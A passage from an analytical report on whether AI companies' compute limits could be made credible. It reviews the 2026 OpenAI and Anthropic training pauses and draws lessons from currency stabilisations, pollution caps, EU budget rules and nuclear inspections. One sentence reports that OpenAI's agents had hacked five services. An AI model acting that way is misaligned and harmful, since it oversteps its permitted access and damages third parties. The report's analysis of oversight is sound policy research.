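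The six-week delay is a real sacrifice for Anthropic. If the company leads a rival by three months, the delay gives up half of that lead. The evaluation group METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay now gives up more progress than it would have then. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. But small-scale research continues, and Amodei concedes in his notes that it will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

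Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use that model for research meant to make its next models more capable. Mynavi News explains that this gives human researchers time to study the new model, and that Anthropic may still use the model for safety and security research during the wait if it passes internal safety checks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

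The wait addresses the main worry behind the researchers' statement, which is that AI will build its own successors. METR's researchers believed that AI assistance explained much of Anthropic's acceleration. But two weeks is short, and the rule depends on separating safety work from capability work, which is hard to enforce. An engineer who uses the new model to find faults in a training program may be making the next model safer or more capable, and often both.

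Anthropic has invited independent evaluators to work inside the company, where they could in principle check both measures. Mowshowitz doubts that they have the full access Anthropic promised.

### How the promises compare

| Promise | Wording | Could an outsider check it? | Cost of keeping it | Cost of breaking it | Who could change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, July 2023** | "20% of the compute we've secured to date", over four years | No, because there was no agreed way to count | A fifth of its mid-2023 compute | Resignations and bad press | OpenAI |
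| **Anthropic, until February 2026** | Pause training if capabilities outgrow control (Axios' description) | The policy was public, but Anthropic judged its own level of control | Losing ground to rivals during a pause | Unknown, since Anthropic withdrew the pledge | Anthropic |
| **OpenAI, August 2026** | Two-week RL pause; largest run "remains on hold" | No | Delayed training, plus the new monitoring | No set penalty | OpenAI, perhaps within its commitments to attorneys general |
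| **OpenAI, September 2026** | Pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for the most capable models | No | Delayed training and engineering projects | No set penalty | As in August |
| **Anthropic, November 2026** | Start pretraining in January, at least six weeks late | Only with inside access | Six weeks, and more than 100 staff moved | Embarrassment if it came out | Anthropic |
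| **Anthropic, 14-day wait** | No capabilities research with a new frontier model for 14 days | Only with inside access | Two weeks without its best research tool | Embarrassment if it came out | Anthropic, which calls it a trial |

None of these promises comes close to being a hard cap, which is a limit that the bound party cannot exceed at any price or change on its own.

Jennifer Wang and colleagues tried to score voluntary promises more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned eight commitments that AI companies had made to the White House from 2023 onward into a detailed rubric, then scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%. On protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

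OpenAI came first in that study with 83%. This doesn't contradict Kahn's report, because none of the eight commitments set an amount of compute. The method also rewards disclosure, so a company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose this gets no points for it. The scores are therefore a poor guide to whether a company would obey a compute cap without monitoring.

### How much should a rival read into the 2026 pauses?

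The favourable reading of the pauses is that the companies wanted more than good publicity, which they could have got for less money. Forkast describes OpenAI's August decision as the first time a leading AI company had stopped its largest training effort over safety concerns, and treats it as an operational decision rather than a gesture. OpenAI and Anthropic both moved engineers away from profitable work while competing fiercely with each other. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security since April.

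Sceptics point out that OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman was discussing a voluntary industry pause just as OpenAI ran short of compute. The company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand for its new model, Astra, was so high. A company short of compute may want to move chips from training to serving customers. There is no evidence that this explains the August pause, which came before the shortage Siddiqui describes. But outsiders cannot rule out such motives without knowing where the compute went.

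The companies also kept releasing advanced models while they called for a slowdown, as the Washington Post observed in a report relayed by The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Neither company had promised to stop, so this is less hypocritical than it sounds. Altman wrote in September that "pace" does not mean "stop", only that progress should be slower than it could be (Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026)). Nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would have gone otherwise, so it is very hard to show that the company has failed to meet this standard.

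A pause is weak evidence that a company would obey a cap on computing power if a company with no interest in restraint would probably have paused too. OpenAI had selfish reasons to stop and repair its defences after its agents had hacked five services. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI would obey a cap. If companies that obey caps would pause after such an incident 90% of the time, and other companies would do so 60% of the time, the pause should raise the rival's estimate only to 60%.

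A rival could learn more from Anthropic's delay, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. If an obedient company would delay training without an incident 50% of the time and a disobedient one 10% of the time, the rival should raise the probability it assigns to Anthropic being obedient from 50% to 83%. These probabilities are invented, and both calculations assume the company did what it announced.

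Anthropic also had something to gain. Its shares, which had been listed for only eleven days, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have been responding to another part of the same essay, which described how Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own. Mynavi News reports that shares in several software companies fell that day. Still, the rise makes it harder to argue that the delay hurt Anthropic's owners. Some critics suspect a longer-term motive. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would favour it over its competitors. UA.News reports that the economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees, because companies that capture their regulators usually do so slowly and privately, whereas this debate is public.

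The 2026 pauses are decent evidence that both companies will accept some delay when they are worried about their own systems, but much weaker evidence that either would stay under a cap when its models seemed safe and a rival was catching up. Anthropic's delay will be more informative if evaluators with inside access confirm that pretraining did not start before January.

### Two proposals on one day

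Amodei wrote in the November essay that people should not rely on big technology companies to regulate themselves as "a complete solution". He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, and to let regulators block dangerous models. He argues that only a law can ensure that companies across the industry comply.

A few hours after he published it, Altman and Brockman responded with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which could rise as safety methods improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they also wrote that OpenAI had paused training in September at a "real competitive cost" and was making major safety decisions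 without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Altman and Brockman did not explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

They would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations, so a lower number is better. OpenAI has started to publish its own figures, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that they are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also cannot verify the figures, because they come from OpenAI's internal code. A company could therefore report that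 it was below a threshold and its rivals could not check, just as the Superalignment team could not count its 20%.

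## How have monetary authorities regained belief in a limit?

Like the AI companies now, governments that have debased their currencies must get people to believe in a new limit after earlier promises failed. The evidence on money is much better, because anyone can see what a currency is worth. In Germany, Austria and Britain, belief returned within days or weeks of an announcement. In the United States it took years. Argentina regained it quickly but lost it again a decade later.

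### Germany, 1923–24

The German government destroyed trust in the mark by printing it to pay its bills. After the First World War it owed reparations of uncertain size, and when French troops occupied the Ruhr industrial district in January 1923, it paid the workers there to strike. *Stopping Hyperinflations Past and Present* (Dornbusch and Fischer, 1986) reports that by November, taxes covered only 1.3% of government spending. *Hyperinflation after the First World War in Central Europe* (James, 2024) recounts that Rudolf Havenstein, the head of the central bank, considered it his patriotic duty to keep printing money and boasted of the 132 printing works he had found to help. Wholesale prices rose more than a trillionfold in ten years.

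The government had already tried to stop the inflation once, in February 1923, by fixing the exchange rate and using its reserves to defend the rate. Prices stopped rising, but the government kept printing money for the Ruhr and had to abandon the fixed rate that spring. In October alone, the price of a dollar rose about 260-fold.

A decree of 15 October 1923 set the limit that finally worked. The decree created a new bank, the Rentenbank, and a new currency, the Rentenmark, worth a trillion old marks. The bank could issue at most 3.2 billion Rentenmarks and lend at most 1.2 billion of them to the government. Sargent (1982), in *The Ends of Four Big Inflations*, notes that the government was then paying for almost all its spending with new notes, so the lending limit would soon force it to tax more or spend less.

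No outside body monitored these ceilings at first. The Rentenbank's managers had to enforce them, and when the government tested the ceilings in December, the managers made clear that they would not lend more. Germans could also punish a breach by abandoning the currency, as they had just done with the old one. By October they were using foreign money worth at least as much as all the central bank's notes.

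Prices stopped rising almost at once, and wholesale prices fell 15% between mid-November and January. Lenders were slower to trust the new currency. At the end of December they still charged more than half a percent a day, which compounds to over 500% a year. Dornbusch and Fischer suggest that lenders may have expected the reform to collapse, or that money was scarce after the inflation had wiped out its value.

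Unemployment among German union members rose from 9.9% in September 1923 to 26.5% in January 1924, then fell to 10.4% by April. The government cut its workforce by a quarter. Sargent emphasises that Germany produced more in 1924 than in 1923, but the occupation of the Ruhr had made 1923 an unusually bad year.

### Austria, from 1922

After the First World War, Austria had an empire's bureaucracy but only a small country's tax base. The government covered more than half its spending by borrowing, mostly from the central bank, which increased the number of crowns in circulation 288-fold between March 1919 and August 1922. In February 1922, Britain lent Austria money and had a representative in Vienna control how it was spent, according to Hansard (1922), the record of the British Parliament. The loan steadied the exchange rate for only a month.

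In October 1922, Austria signed an agreement with the League of Nations. The government promised to balance its budget, dismiss 100,000 state employees and set up an independent central bank that could lend to it only against an equal amount of gold or foreign assets. In return, Austria would get an international loan of 650 million gold crowns.

The League sent Alfred Zimmerman, the mayor of Rotterdam, as commissioner to monitor whether Austria kept these promises. Zimmerman controlled the release of the loan money, so if the government broke its promises, it risked losing funds it needed to pay its staff. He answered to the League's Council. According to *Austria, the League of Nations, and the Birth of Multilateral Financial Control*, this arrangement kept Austria's neighbours and foreign creditors from using the rescue for their own ends.

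The crown stopped falling on 25 August 1922, while the League was still negotiating with Austria and the government was still printing money. Prices peaked three weeks later. But historians disagree about when Austrians came to trust the plan. Nathan Marcus dates this to after 22 November, when the government and the opposition reached a compromise, according to Kolasa's (2019) review of his history. Dornbusch and Fischer note that confidence faltered in October and again early in 1923, and became secure only when the central bank's gold reserves started to grow in March. The prospect of the League's help was enough to stop the panic, but Austria's own actions seem to have made the recovery last.

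The number of Austrians receiving unemployment benefits rose from 83,000 in December 1922 to 167,000 in March 1923. It fell to 76,000 by November but was above 200,000 in early 1926. The loan was also expensive. Austria-Forum, an online encyclopedia, puts its effective yield at 8.6% to 10.2%, and Austria had to leave about half the proceeds in foreign banks, where they earned 3% to 4%. Warnock (2016) argues in *The first bailout* that the programme worsened tensions that contributed to Austria's crisis in the 1930s.

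Zimmerman also became a hated figure. He warned Austrians that financial control could never end while "reckless strikes and fevered frivolities" continued, TIME reported. The League's Council voted to end his control in June 1926, but after a banking crisis in 1931 Austria had to accept foreign supervision again.

### The United States, 1979–82

American inflation rose from about 1% a year in the early 1960s to 13% in 1979. Presidents had pressed the Federal Reserve, the central bank, to keep interest rates low. Donald Kohn (2026), a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, cites Richard Nixon's pressure on Arthur Burns, its chairman at the time, as a notable case.

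In October 1979, Paul Volcker, the second chairman after Burns, announced that the Federal Reserve would limit the growth of the money supply and let interest rates rise as far as necessary. The Federal Reserve set these limits itself and could change them. It published money supply figures every week, and Congress regularly questioned Volcker about them, but no law penalised the Federal Reserve for missing its limits. Volcker's main reason to persist was that another retreat would have made the next promise even harder to believe.

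In the spring of 1980 the economy slid into recession, and short-term interest rates fell from over 17% in April to about 9% in July, although inflation was still around 13%. This gave new evidence to people who expected the Federal Reserve to give up on reducing inflation. The Federal Reserve then tightened policy again and kept it tight through a much deeper recession. Inflation fell to 3.8% in 1982, but unemployment rose from 6% when Volcker announced the policy to 10.8% at the end of 1982.

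Even then, investors were not convinced. The yield on ten-year government bonds peaked at almost 16% in September 1981, two years after the announcement. In June 1984 it was still above 13%, though inflation was only about 4%. Large government deficits may explain part of that gap, but fear that inflation would return probably explains part of it too.

Sargent, whose study appeared during the disinflation, argued that a believable change of policy would cost much less than most economists predicted. A widely cited estimate put the cost of lowering inflation by one percentage point at $220 billion, or about 9% of a year's output in a $2,500 billion economy. Laurence Ball later calculated that the actual cost was slightly under 2% per point. Cutting inflation by nine points therefore cost about 16% of a year's output, compared with the roughly 80% implied by the estimate. Sargent was right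 that the estimate was far too high, but the disinflation was still very painful, as one would expect if people doubted that the policy would last.

In 1982 Volcker moved away from the money targets because financial deregulation had weakened the relationship between money growth and inflation. He could drop them without giving up the fight against inflation because the public could see inflation itself. Compute is also only a proxy, and better algorithms could make a compute limit a poor guide. But a regulator who dropped the limit for that reason would have no equally familiar figure to show that the underlying goal had not changed.

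### The Bank of England, 1997

British governments had missed a series of monetary limits. Inflation reached 27% in 1975, and the money-growth targets of the 1980s worked poorly. In 1990 Britain joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which kept the pound within a band against other European currencies. On 16 September 1992 the government said it would raise interest rates to 15% to defend the pound, but it stopped defending it that evening. It adopted an inflation target the next month, but the finance minister still set interest rates and sometimes rejected the Bank of England's advice to raise them.

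On 6 May 1997, five days after the Labour Party won a general election, the new chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates itself. The government kept the power to choose the inflation target, which it set at 2.5%. A committee of officials and outside experts would vote on rates each month and publish its votes. If inflation missed the target by more than one percentage point in either direction, the governor would have to write the chancellor an open letter explaining why.

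A letter is a mild penalty, but it would be public and would come soon after the miss. The Bank did not have to write one until 2007.

Investors' reaction was easy to measure because Britain sold two kinds of government bonds, one paying fixed amounts and the other paying amounts that rose with prices. The difference between their yields is roughly the inflation that investors expect, plus some compensation for the risk of being wrong. For long-dated bonds, this difference had been about 4 percentage points. It started to fall within hours of the announcement and dropped by roughly half a point over the following days.

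The change did little harm to Britain's economy. Interest rates rose for about a year, but unemployment kept falling. The Bank also had an easier job than Volcker, who had to start by establishing a record of low inflation. In Britain, inflation was already close to the target and had been fairly low for almost five years, and Brown's announcement made that record more believable.

### Argentina, 1991–2002

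Several of the Argentine government's stabilisation plans had failed by 1990. The 1985 plan introduced a new currency, the austral, which soon lost most of its value. Prices rose about fiftyfold during 1989. In January 1990 the government converted many bank deposits into ten-year bonds, so even savers who had left their money in a bank lost access to it.

Argentina's Convertibility Law, which took effect in April 1991, fixed the exchange rate and required the central bank to hold reserves worth as much as all the money it had issued. A new peso, worth one dollar, replaced the austral the following January. The central bank could count some of the government's dollar bonds towards the reserves, but otherwise it could create a peso only when it obtained a dollar.

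Argentines could check the promise by exchanging their pesos for dollars. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lent to Argentina, also reviewed its finances. Repealing the law required a vote of Congress, and leaving the arrangement became more damaging as companies, households and the government borrowed in dollars. If the peso lost half its value, a debtor who earned pesos would owe twice as many of them. These debts were a burnt bridge of the kind Schelling described, and people took the promise seriously. Monthly inflation fell from 27% in February 1991 to under 3% in May, and annual inflation was about 4% by 1994.

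Argentina's economy grew quickly at first, but the peg prevented the government from devaluing when conditions worsened. After Mexico's currency crisis in 1995, unemployment passed 18%. Another recession began in 1998, and Brazil, a major trading partner, devalued its currency early in 1999. By 2001 the government was struggling to borrow. It removed the central bank's governor and changed the law so that the peso would eventually follow the euro as well as the dollar, which made people doubt the peg even more. Depositors withdrew roughly a fifth of their money that year, and in December the government restricted withdrawals.

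Congress ended the peg in the first week of January 2002. By June a dollar cost almost four pesos. The economy shrank by about 11% in 2002, and unemployment rose above 21%.

The cost of leaving made Argentina's peg believable for ten years, but it did not prevent the peg's collapse and made that collapse much more damaging. In the emergency, the Argentine Congress took only a few days to repeal the legal limit, although the usual defence of such limits is that legislatures are slow to repeal them.

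### Was it the rule, the monitor or the budget?

Sargent compared four countries that ended hyperinflations in the 1920s with a neighbour, Czechoslovakia, that avoided one. He concluded that two linked changes restored belief in a limit: the central bank could legally refuse to lend to the government, and the government's budget no longer needed such loans. The table compares these cases with two earlier attempts that failed.

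| Attempt | Legal limit on creating money | Outside monitor | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Czechoslovakia, 1919** | Yes | No | Modest deficits from 1920 | No hyperinflation |
| **Austria, February 1922** | No | British control of loan spending | Large deficit | Crown steady for a month |
| **Austria, August 1922** | Yes, once the plan took effect | League commissioner | Balanced within two years | Prices stabilised |
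| **Germany, February 1923** | No, only a fixed exchange rate | No | Large deficit | Peg failed |
| **Germany, November 1923** | Yes | None at first | Surplus by January 1924 | Prices stabilised |
| **Hungary, 1924** | Yes | League commissioner | Surplus in 1924–25 | Prices stabilised |
| **Poland, 1924** | Yes | No | Brief surplus, then large deficit | Inflation returned within a year |

The budget seems most likely to have been the decisive factor. Public finances improved lastingly in every attempt that lasted and in none that failed. Poland had a legal limit, but its attempt failed when the deficit returned. Czechoslovakia and Germany both succeeded at first without an outside monitor. But seven attempts are too few to be sure, and the factors are not independent, because a government that cannot borrow from its central bank has to repair its budget.

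Austria's exchange rate also recovered before the government changed the law or balanced its budget, and before any commissioner arrived. Investors reacted to the prospect of all three, so the timing does not show which mattered most.

James gives outside intervention more credit than Sargent does. He describes hyperinflation as a political paralysis that countries could rarely end by themselves, and argues that the hyperinflations Sargent treats as "laboratory" experiments stopped only when outsiders stepped in. This fits Austria and Hungary well but Germany less well, because German prices had stopped rising months before the 1924 conference that reduced the country's reparations and arranged a foreign loan. Outside help may have mattered more for keeping German prices stable than for stopping the inflation.

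A monitor may also matter most where trust is lowest. Santaella (1993), in *Stabilization Programs and External Enforcement*, studied six League-sponsored programmes and found that countries with worse credibility problems relied more on outside enforcement. If the League's commissioners went mainly to the hardest cases, a simple comparison of supervised and unsupervised countries would understate how much the commissioners helped.

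Dornbusch and Fischer accept that budgets mattered but point out that some stabilisation attempts failed even when budgets were improving. They also emphasise fixed exchange rates and very high interest rates. A separate paper by Dornbusch, *Stopping Hyperinflation*, describes Germany's stabilisation as more accidental than the classic accounts suggest. High interest rates ruined speculators who had borrowed marks to bet against the currency, which helped the reform survive long enough for people to believe in it.

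Poland also shows how a government can stay within a limit and still defeat its purpose. Its new central bank could lend the government no more than 50 million zlotys, but the Treasury could issue coins and small notes. During 1925 this small change rose from 141 million to 419 million zlotys, an increase almost as large as the year's budget deficit. Dornbusch and Fischer conclude that a government determined to get round such restrictions "will find a way". Argentina had a similar problem in 2001, when Buenos Aires and other provinces paid their staff in small bonds that people used as money.

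An AI company under a compute cap could do the same by moving its research to computing power that the rule doesn't count, such as rented chips. If its lenders and shareholders expect it to keep building much better models, it will be under pressure to find such gaps, just as Poland's deficit pushed its government to issue small change. A cap would be easier to believe if the company could pay its bills while obeying it, for example by selling the freed compute to customers.

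### Does central bank independence cause low inflation?

Before 1980, only five central banks had much independence from their governments (González-Páramo, 2024, *In Defense of Central Bank Independence against its Enthusiasts*). By the late 1990s independence was common, and inflation had fallen in most rich countries. Economists have tried to work out whether independence caused the fall in inflation.

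Studies of central bank independence usually start by scoring each country's law. Davide Romelli's index scores 42 components from 0 to 1, including who appoints the governor, how long the governor serves and whether the bank may lend to the government. González-Páramo, a former member of the European Central Bank's executive board, reviews the more careful recent studies and finds that greater legal independence significantly reduces inflation, even in autocracies. The effect was weaker in the late 2010s, when inflation was very low almost everywhere.

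The main objection is that countries that dislike inflation may both create independent central banks and choose policies that keep inflation low. The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that banks and other financial firms, which lose from inflation, lobby for both. González-Páramo's history lends this some support, since he thinks public aversion to inflation and pressure from the financial sector helped independence spread. Recent studies try to correct for this statistically, but researchers cannot assign independence to countries at random.

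The British case is closer to an experiment. Expected inflation fell on 6 May 1997, and the public's dislike of inflation cannot have changed much that morning. Independence may not have caused the whole half-point fall, because investors may also have been learning that the new Labour government was more cautious than they had feared. Still, the timing is hard to explain if independence merely accompanies low inflation.

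American experience shows that legal independence isn't enough. The Federal Reserve was one of the five independent central banks before 1980, and it still allowed the inflation of the 1970s. The law governing it did not change when Volcker took over. QuantEcon's *The Rise and Fall of U.S. Inflation*, a lecture based on Sargent's book about the American case, describes a government that keeps revising its estimate of how inflation affects unemployment. If policymakers learned that inflation raised employment less than they had thought, they had less reason to break their promises.

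### Governments can take the power back

Turkey shows how a government can weaken an independent central bank. In 2018 President Erdoğan gave himself the power to appoint the governor and the committee that sets interest rates. He dismissed governors in 2019, 2020 and 2021, the last two after they raised rates. Inflation reached 85% in October 2022. The central bank still had an official inflation target, but people had little reason to believe its governor could act on it.

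The Federal Reserve has come under similar pressure since 2025. President Trump has repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, partly to reduce the cost of government debt. In August 2025 he announced that he was removing one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over allegations about her mortgages. She denied wrongdoing and sued to keep her post. Kohn said in May 2026 that threats to the Federal Reserve's independence had reached levels not seen since 1951, when it gained the freedom to set interest rates without regard to the Treasury's borrowing costs.

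American law allows a president to remove a Federal Reserve governor only "for cause", which generally means serious misconduct. Kohn explains that this protection also depends on an unwritten rule that presidents do not treat policy disagreement as cause, and he says Trump has in effect challenged that rule. He was troubled by how little Congress had done about it, though he thought broad support for independence had largely held. The American case therefore suggests that delegation is vulnerable, and Turkey's experience suggests that a government can reverse it.

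An agency that enforced a compute cap would probably be easier to capture than the Federal Reserve, which is more than a century old and has many defenders in finance. The new agency would start with no track record and would restrict some of the country's most valuable companies.

### Why compute is harder to observe than money

During Austria's inflation, people asked every afternoon for the crown's exchange rate in Zurich, which they could learn without an inspector or the government's cooperation. Statistical offices now publish inflation every month, and households can compare the figures with what they pay in shops. But how an AI company divides its chips between research and customers is private, so cheating can go unnoticed for longer and concern for reputation deters it less.

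In monetary policy, markets also show whether people believe a promise. Investors reacted to Brown's announcement within hours, and bond yields showed Volcker that he had not yet convinced them. No market measures belief in a compute cap as well. The hourly price of renting chips reflects demand from customers as well as from researchers, so it could stay high while every company obeyed the cap. Long-term chip orders are better evidence of what companies expect, but companies disclose only some of them, and only after committing to the chips.

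A central bank also issues the currency it promises to limit, so it can refuse to create more. But a compute agency would have to restrain companies that hold the chips. An outside monitor is therefore more important for compute than it was for money. Germany could stabilise prices without one partly because any citizen could see whether the Rentenbank was failing.

The benefits of restraint also differ, because a country with a stable currency gains even if its neighbours keep printing money, while an AI company gains from a cap only if its rivals keep to it too. Dornbusch and Fischer suggest that instability in Germany and Poland even helped Austria, because investors looking for safety bought crowns.

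## What have pollution caps, budget rules and nuclear inspections shown?

A compute regulator would police things that belong to someone else, as environmental agencies and nuclear inspectors do but central banks do not. The American acid rain programme tests a metered cap with automatic fines. Europe's budget rules test fines that politicians must vote for. Nuclear inspectors have had to look for things that nobody declared, and the 2015 deal with Iran tests limits agreed between hostile states.

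### American power plants

Coal-burning power plants emit sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. In 1990 Congress set up the Acid Rain Program to cut these emissions to roughly half their 1980 level. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues a limited number of allowances, each covering one ton of sulphur dioxide. Since 2010 the limit has been 8.95 million tons a year. Each year, a plant's owner must hold one allowance for every ton the plant emitted. The owner can sell spare allowances or save them for later.

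The gas leaves through a chimney, where it is easy to measure. *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, which contains the program's rules, requires owners to install meters that run continuously. If a meter fails and the owner cannot show what the plant emitted in the meantime, the EPA must treat the plant as if it had run without pollution controls, so owners gain nothing by switching off a meter.

The same law sets a fine of $2,000 for each excess ton, which the EPA raises with inflation. The owner has to pay without waiting for a demand. The EPA also deducts the excess tons from the plant's allowances for the following year. If a plant emits 500 excess tons, its owner pays $1 million in 1990 dollars and loses 500 future allowances. The owner could have bought the missing allowances for $75,000 at $150 each, a plausible price in the late 1990s.

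According to EPA's *Program Compliance and Market Activity*, every facility in the pollution cap program held enough allowances in 2022, and compliance has historically been "exceptionally high".

The fines probably explain only part of the compliance, because complying turned out to be cheap. Railways had begun to deliver low-sulphur coal from Wyoming at low prices. In 1995, the program's first year, the plants it covered emitted 5.3 million tons and had allowances for 8.7 million. By 2022 emissions were so far below the cap that full compliance was only weak evidence that the fines worked. The mid-2000s were a harder test because an allowance cost about $1,600 at the end of 2005, but compliance still stayed close to 100%.

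A change in the rules then hurt owners who had cut their emissions early. In 2005 the EPA issued stricter limits for eastern states that relied on the same allowances. A court ruled against those limits in 2008, and the EPA's replacement used new allowances. By 2012 an old allowance cost less than a dollar, so the ones owners had saved were nearly worthless. An AI company considering cutting its compute ahead of schedule would want to know that a later rule won't make its credit for those cuts worthless.

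A compute regulator could copy the EPA's treatment of missing data by counting unexplained chip-hours as capabilities compute. Suppose company A records 18% of its chip-hours as going to capabilities and leaves another 5% unexplained. The regulator would put A at 23%, over a 20% ceiling. A would then have a strong reason to keep complete logs, and the inspector wouldn't have to prove how A used the unexplained hours.

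Ton-for-ton repayment would work less well. Suppose A may use 200,000 H100-equivalents for capabilities this year but uses 230,000. It would then have to stay 30,000 below next year's ceiling. If its ceiling grew with its fleet, by 3.3 times, to 660,000, the repayment would be less than 5% of the new ceiling. A company in a close race would willingly exceed its limit now and repay the excess later.

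Tradable allowances may not suit limits on compute. A ton of sulphur dioxide does broadly similar harm whichever plant emits it, although the harm varies with location. But if AI companies could trade compute allowances, the richest could buy enough to build a far more capable model than the cap's designers intended.

The EPA also had two advantages that a compute regulator would lack. A chimney meter measures the harmful gas itself, whereas a meter on a chip counts operations without showing what they are for. And the EPA never had to search for secret power plants, because a plant has to connect to the grid to sell electricity.

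### European budget rules

The countries that planned to share the euro agreed in the 1992 Maastricht Treaty to keep their budget deficits to no more than 3% of gross domestic product. They worried that other members would bear the cost if one government borrowed too much. Theo Waigel, Germany's finance minister, wanted automatic fines for breaking the limit, but other governments objected. Under the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could only recommend each step towards a fine, and the countries' finance ministers voted on whether to take it.

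The penalties looked severe. An offender would first make an interest-free deposit of 0.2% of its GDP, plus a tenth of the amount by which its deficit exceeded 3% of GDP, up to a total of 0.5%. If it did not correct the deficit within two years, the deposit became a fine. Germany, with a deficit of about 4% in 2003, would have owed a deposit of about 0.3% of GDP, or more than €6 billion.

Germany and France both had deficits of about 4% of GDP. In November 2003 the European Commission recommended moving both countries to the last stage before sanctions, but the finance ministers put both cases on hold. A country could not vote on its own case, but France could vote on Germany's and Germany could vote on France's. Other ministers also had reason to be lenient, since their own countries might be next. Portugal, a much smaller country, had raised its sales tax and cut spending after breaking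 the limit in 2001.

The Commission took the ministers to the EU's Court of Justice. In July 2004 the court annulled their decision to put the cases on hold, but held that it could not overturn their failure to approve the Commission's recommendations. Governments rewrote the Pact in 2005 to allow more exceptions and longer deadlines.

After the debt crisis that began in Greece, the European Union tried to take decisions about budget fines away from national ministers. Under rules adopted in 2011, a fine proposed by the European Commission takes effect unless a large majority of ministers votes against it within ten days. Allies of the country being fined therefore have to organise a majority to block the fine, whereas before they only had to withhold their votes.

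Spain and Portugal were the first serious test of the new rules. Spain's deficit was 5.1% of GDP in 2015 and Portugal's was 4.4%, both well above the targets set to bring them back to 3%. In July 2016 the ministers agreed that neither country had done enough. The Commission could then have proposed fines of up to 0.2% of GDP, about €2 billion for Spain. It proposed fines of zero, citing the difficult economic circumstances and the two governments' promises, and the ministers let that stand. The new rules had shifted the power to waive fines from the ministers to the Commission, and the Commission used it. Its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had answered "because it is France" two months earlier when asked why the Commission had given France extra time.

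By 2024 no country had paid a fine for an excessive deficit. But the EU fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had misreported its spending, and Austria about €27 million in 2018 over false figures from Salzburg. These fines were much smaller than a deficit fine would have been, and false accounts are harder to excuse than a recession. If the same holds for compute, a regulator may find it easier to punish a false report than an honestly reported breach of the cap.

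The 3% limit seems to have influenced governments anyway. Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender, economists at the IMF, found in 2018 that deficits in the EU cluster around 3%, with fewer very large deficits than they would expect without the limit. But they also found fewer surpluses, which suggests that some governments treated the limit as a target. Companies might treat a 20% ceiling on capabilities compute the same way.

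A compute agreement that let its members vote on each other's fines would invite the same bargaining, especially if the largest members were in breach. Making fines stand unless members voted to block them would help only if nobody else could quietly drop the case first. The Acid Rain Program's formula leaves much less room for bargaining, because the fine is due whether or not anyone proposes it.

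European ministers had a better excuse for not fining governments over their deficits than a compute regulator would have for sparing an AI company. Deficits grow in recessions, when tax revenue falls, and a fine makes them worse. An AI company decides how many chips to use for research and can reassign them within days. A government could still spare a company that it regarded as a national champion or whose products it needed.

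### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them. They declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body whose inspectors check it. Before 1991 the checks were mostly bookkeeping. Inspectors compared a plant's accounts with its stock, weighed and measured samples, and used seals and cameras to detect whether anyone had moved material between visits.

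Inspectors went about twice a year to Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, to check the fuel of its research reactors. They never found any missing, including on their last visit before the Gulf War, in November 1990.

Iraq was meanwhile running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors did not visit. Iraq was also building enrichment plants elsewhere and designing the weapon at a separate site. One of its enrichment methods used huge electromagnets to separate uranium atoms by weight. Few people were looking for this method because the United States had used it during the Second World War and later abandoned it as inefficient.

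After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. With help from intelligence agencies and defectors, they found Iraq's largely undeclared nuclear programme within months. Earlier inspections had confirmed that the declared fuel was where Iraq said it was, so the declaration was correct, but they had not revealed that it was incomplete and left out most of the programme.

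Even Iraq's declared fuel had been less safe than the inspectors' reports suggested. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to make a single bomb from that fuel before inspectors could stop it. The Gulf War interrupted the plan. Inspections six months apart can show that material was present on both dates, but a determined government may be able to misuse it in between.

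The IAEA already had a legal right to request "special inspections" at undeclared sites, but it had never used it to look for a secret programme, partly because it had little information about where to look. Its member states responded with a new agreement, the Model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in May 1997. States that adopt it declare more and open more places to inspectors.

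| | Before 1991 | Under the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| **What a state declares** | Nuclear material and the facilities that hold it | Also uranium mines, enrichment research, workshops that make centrifuge parts, and all buildings on nuclear sites |
| **Where inspectors routinely go** | Agreed points in declared facilities | Any building on a nuclear site, other declared locations, and in some cases places the state never declared |
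| **Notice** | Often a week | Usually 24 hours, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting |
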